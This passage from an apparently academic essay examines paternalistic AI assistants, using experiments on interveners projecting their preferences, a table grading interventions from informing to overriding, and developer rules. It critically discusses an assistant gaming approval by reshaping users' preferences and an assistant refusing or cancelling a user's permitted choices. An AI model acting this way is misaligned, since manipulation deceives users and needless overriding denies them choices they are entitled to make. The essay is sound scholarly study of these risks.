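Grossmann tested what happens when interveners know more about the person they are deciding for. His participants, mostly students in Cologne, could let someone choose between a safe sum and a lottery, or impose one of the two. The lottery paid slightly more on average but had a 20 percent chance of paying nothing. The interveners' own pay didn't depend on the outcome.

In the first experiment, 300 participants intervened less often when the chooser had learned more about the odds. In the second, with 600 participants, 22 percent intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8 percent when the chooser knew them exactly. Most participants therefore acted roughly as a soft paternalist would. Alice knows the facts about donuts, so she resembles the informed chooser, whom most participants left alone.

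When interveners didn't know what an uninformed chooser would want, those who preferred the safe sum themselves were 26 percentage points more likely to impose it than those who preferred the lottery. Their beliefs about what most people want were biased too, so they couldn't reliably fall back on those. Across all 600 participants, those who preferred the safe sum estimated its popularity about 16 points higher than the others did.

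Grossmann then told interveners which option a particular chooser would pick if fully informed. They were 25 percentage points more likely to impose the safe sum if the chooser preferred it. Their own preference made a difference of 13 percentage points, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no influence or as much influence as the chooser's preference. Grossmann also fitted a model that splits a total weight of 1 between the intervener's own preference and the chooser's. The estimated weight on the intervener's own preference was 0.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Grossmann also cites a study by Buckle and Luhan in which people imposed their own attitude to risk even though they knew the other person's preferences.

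| Intervener and chooser both prefer | Interveners | Imposed that option |
|---|---|---|
| The safe sum | 54 | 43 (80%) |
| The lottery | 23 | 12 (52%) |

The second row is more surprising because 11 of the 23 interveners imposed the safe sum although neither they nor the chooser wanted it. Grossmann suggests that they may have wanted to avoid being responsible for a loss. With only 23 people, the exact share is uncertain, but the possibility is worth taking seriously. Designers who worry about blame could similarly build an assistant that recommends salad to people who don't want it, even if the designers wouldn't want it themselves.

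The experiment also let participants tell a chooser the odds, and about 80 percent did. Of the 290 who could both inform and intervene, 54 withheld the information. Of those 54, 24 percent imposed an option, compared with only 6 percent of those who shared the information. Participants were also about 13 percentage points less likely to inform the chooser if they expected that, without the information, the chooser would lean towards the option they themselves liked. These are correlations, and only 13 people both withheld the information and imposed an option. Still, the results are a reason to require an assistant to share what it knows before it intervenes more strongly.

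People choose an assistant's priors and often judge its inferences, so their preferences can affect its conclusions even though it has no personal tastes to project. Many of the models described earlier did well because their inferences matched those of human observers. If those observers were partly projecting their own preferences, a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce that bias.

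### Approval that the intervention produced

Suppose the app steers Alice to the cafe for a month, and she then says she is glad. Under the hindsight reading of endorsement, her statement is evidence in the app's favour, but its strength depends on what she would have said if the app had been wrong about her goals.

If Alice endorsed the cafe from the start, she might say she is glad with probability 0.9. If she endorsed donuts, and a month of cafe lunches had no effect on her tastes, that probability might be 0.1. Her approval would then favour the app's guess that she endorsed the cafe by 9 to 1. But if a month at the cafe would win over enough donut-lovers to raise the second probability to 0.6, her approval would favour the guess by only 1.5 to 1.

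*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that after choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A person's later approval of an intervention is therefore least informative when the observer had the least evidence of their goals beforehand.

An assistant that tries to maximise later approval may learn to change people instead of helping them. If Alice approves 70 percent of the time when the assistant leaves her tastes alone, and 95 percent of the time after it has trained her to like what it offers, then training her gets the higher score. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight definitions of what an assistant should aim for when it can influence a person's preferences.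 Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the assistant too cautious.

Kanwal and Tran have since proposed judging the whole course of a person's changing preferences by whether it stays coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This is better than a single score at the end, but the last condition has the same problem, because the assistant may have shaped the reflection too.

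Feinberg goes further and denies that later approval can justify an intervention at all. In Arneson's illustration, young adults take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, if their choice is voluntary enough, their future selves have no authority to overrule it. The drawback is that a 20-year-old may do lasting damage to the person they will be at 60. The advantage is that nobody can justify interfering by promising that the person will be grateful later.

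A practitioner who still wants to use later approval can make it better evidence:

- Ask people before the intervention whether they would accept this way of influencing them.
- Compare those who received the help with similar people the assistant left alone.
- Stop the help, explain how it worked, and ask again some weeks later.
- Find out whether steering people the other way would have won just as much approval.

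Each of these checks influences the person being checked. Kanwal and Tran describe asking about preferences as itself an intervention, and cite the finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. If Alice's answer changes with the wording, the assistant should treat her preference as unsettled.

### Reasoning with the person

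If any question can influence the answer, an adviser could influence the person openly and let them argue back. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes an AI adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who they are and one of who they want to become. In Lang's example, a traveller asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser compares the two models and gives the answer most likely to narrow the gap between them.

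Lang sees that the second model will go out of date. The adviser could hold users to the values they started with ("dropping anchor"), but that would trap someone who has outgrown an old ambition. It could instead follow whatever they want to become now ("chasing the horizon"), but that would treat every lapse as a new ideal. Lang proposes that the adviser point out gaps between what users say, what they aspire to and what they do, and work out with them whether they are giving in or changing their minds. He gives the adviser more authority than a flatterer has but doesn't let it decide for the user.

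For Alice, the adviser might point out that she planned in March to avoid donuts on working days but has bought three this week, and ask whether the plan still suits her. This is clearly better than silently rerouting her, because she can correct what the adviser has inferred about her. She might explain that the cafe has got worse, that she is training for a race and needs the calories, or that she would like some help.

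The adviser could still be biased about which gaps it mentions. If it asks about every donut and never about the plan, it is treating the plan as the standard. Lang also wants the adviser to resist radical changes of course unless the user has a radical justification, such as a transformative experience. This may protect someone from a passing mood or a manipulative advert, but it makes giving up an old value harder than keeping it, and few people could offer such a justification for changing what they eat.

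People may also agree at the end of such a conversation because the adviser is persuasive. Lang's case is philosophical, and he reports no trial with users. Researchers could test this by having the adviser argue for the plan with some people, chosen at random, and against it with the rest. If both groups usually ended up agreeing with the adviser, the conversations would be producing endorsement instead of revealing it.

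### Grading the interventions

An assistant can do many things between keeping quiet and taking over. The table lists seven of them in rough order, each with an example for Alice's lunch. It reflects both the soft paternalist's concern with voluntariness and harm and the requirement that the assistant get actual consent whenever it can.

| Intervention | Evidence of endorsement needed | How easily Alice can undo it | Authorisation |
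|---|---|---|---|
| Informing: the cafe closes at two | Very little, if the fact matters to a goal she plausibly has | She can ignore it | None, unless she has asked it to stop |
| Asking: does she still want the cafe? | Enough doubt that her answer could change the help | She can ignore it, though the wording may influence her | None for an occasional question |
| Reminding: she planned on the cafe | An aim that she stated recently | She can dismiss it | A request, or an easy way to turn it off |
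| Adding delay: a donut order waits ten minutes | Advance choices or repeated regret, preferably both | She can wait | Her agreement in advance |
| Changing a default: the cafe comes first | Evidence about her, not only about the average user | One tap, if she notices | A clear notice and a setting she controls |
| Declining to help: it won't order the donut | Her own earlier instruction; otherwise serious harm, whatever she endorses | Easily, if she can order elsewhere | Her instruction, or a limit she knew about |
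| Overriding: it cancels the order | An explicit commitment, or a case like the unsafe bridge | Often not at all | Explicit and revocable, except in an emergency |

How much an intervention restricts Alice can depend on its details. A default she doesn't notice may restrict her more than a refusal she can get around by walking into the shop. Suppose an app makes the cafe the default for 100 users, which makes 60 of them better off by 4 each and 40 worse off by 6 each. The gains and losses cancel out. If 30 of the 40 switch back, losing 0.5 each by switching, total losses fall from 240 to 75 and the default does good overall. Being able to switch back reduces the losses only if people find the option and use it.

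A delay can both protect Alice and provide evidence, like holding the man at the bridge until someone can talk to him. Suppose that after ten minutes Alice still wants her order with probability 0.95 if she endorses eating donuts, and 0.4 if she is only tempted. If she drops the order, this favours temptation by 12 to 1. But delays are annoying, and if annoyance lowers the first probability to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged, the ratio falls to 3 to 1. Franklin and colleagues call obstacles that serve the designer's interest "sludge", and a delay that Alice never agreed to can easily become sludge. Mill's argument about the tax on drink also applies, since ten minutes may amount to a ban for someone with a short lunch break.

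Developers have begun to publish rules on some of these questions. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks the model to consider people's long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, the model should generally lean towards their autonomy, which fits the table's high bar for declining and overriding. But endorsement on reflection is a kind of hypothetical consent, and the constitution doesn't specify how much evidence the model needs before concluding that someone would give it.

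The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. This rule would stop an app from favouring a cafe that pays it. The spec is less clear about whether an assistant may steer Alice towards what it takes to be her own goals, which is the usual risk with inverse planning. According to the table, an app should do this only if it has evidence about Alice herself and she knows about the steering. If either condition is not met and she asks for a donut, the app should order it.
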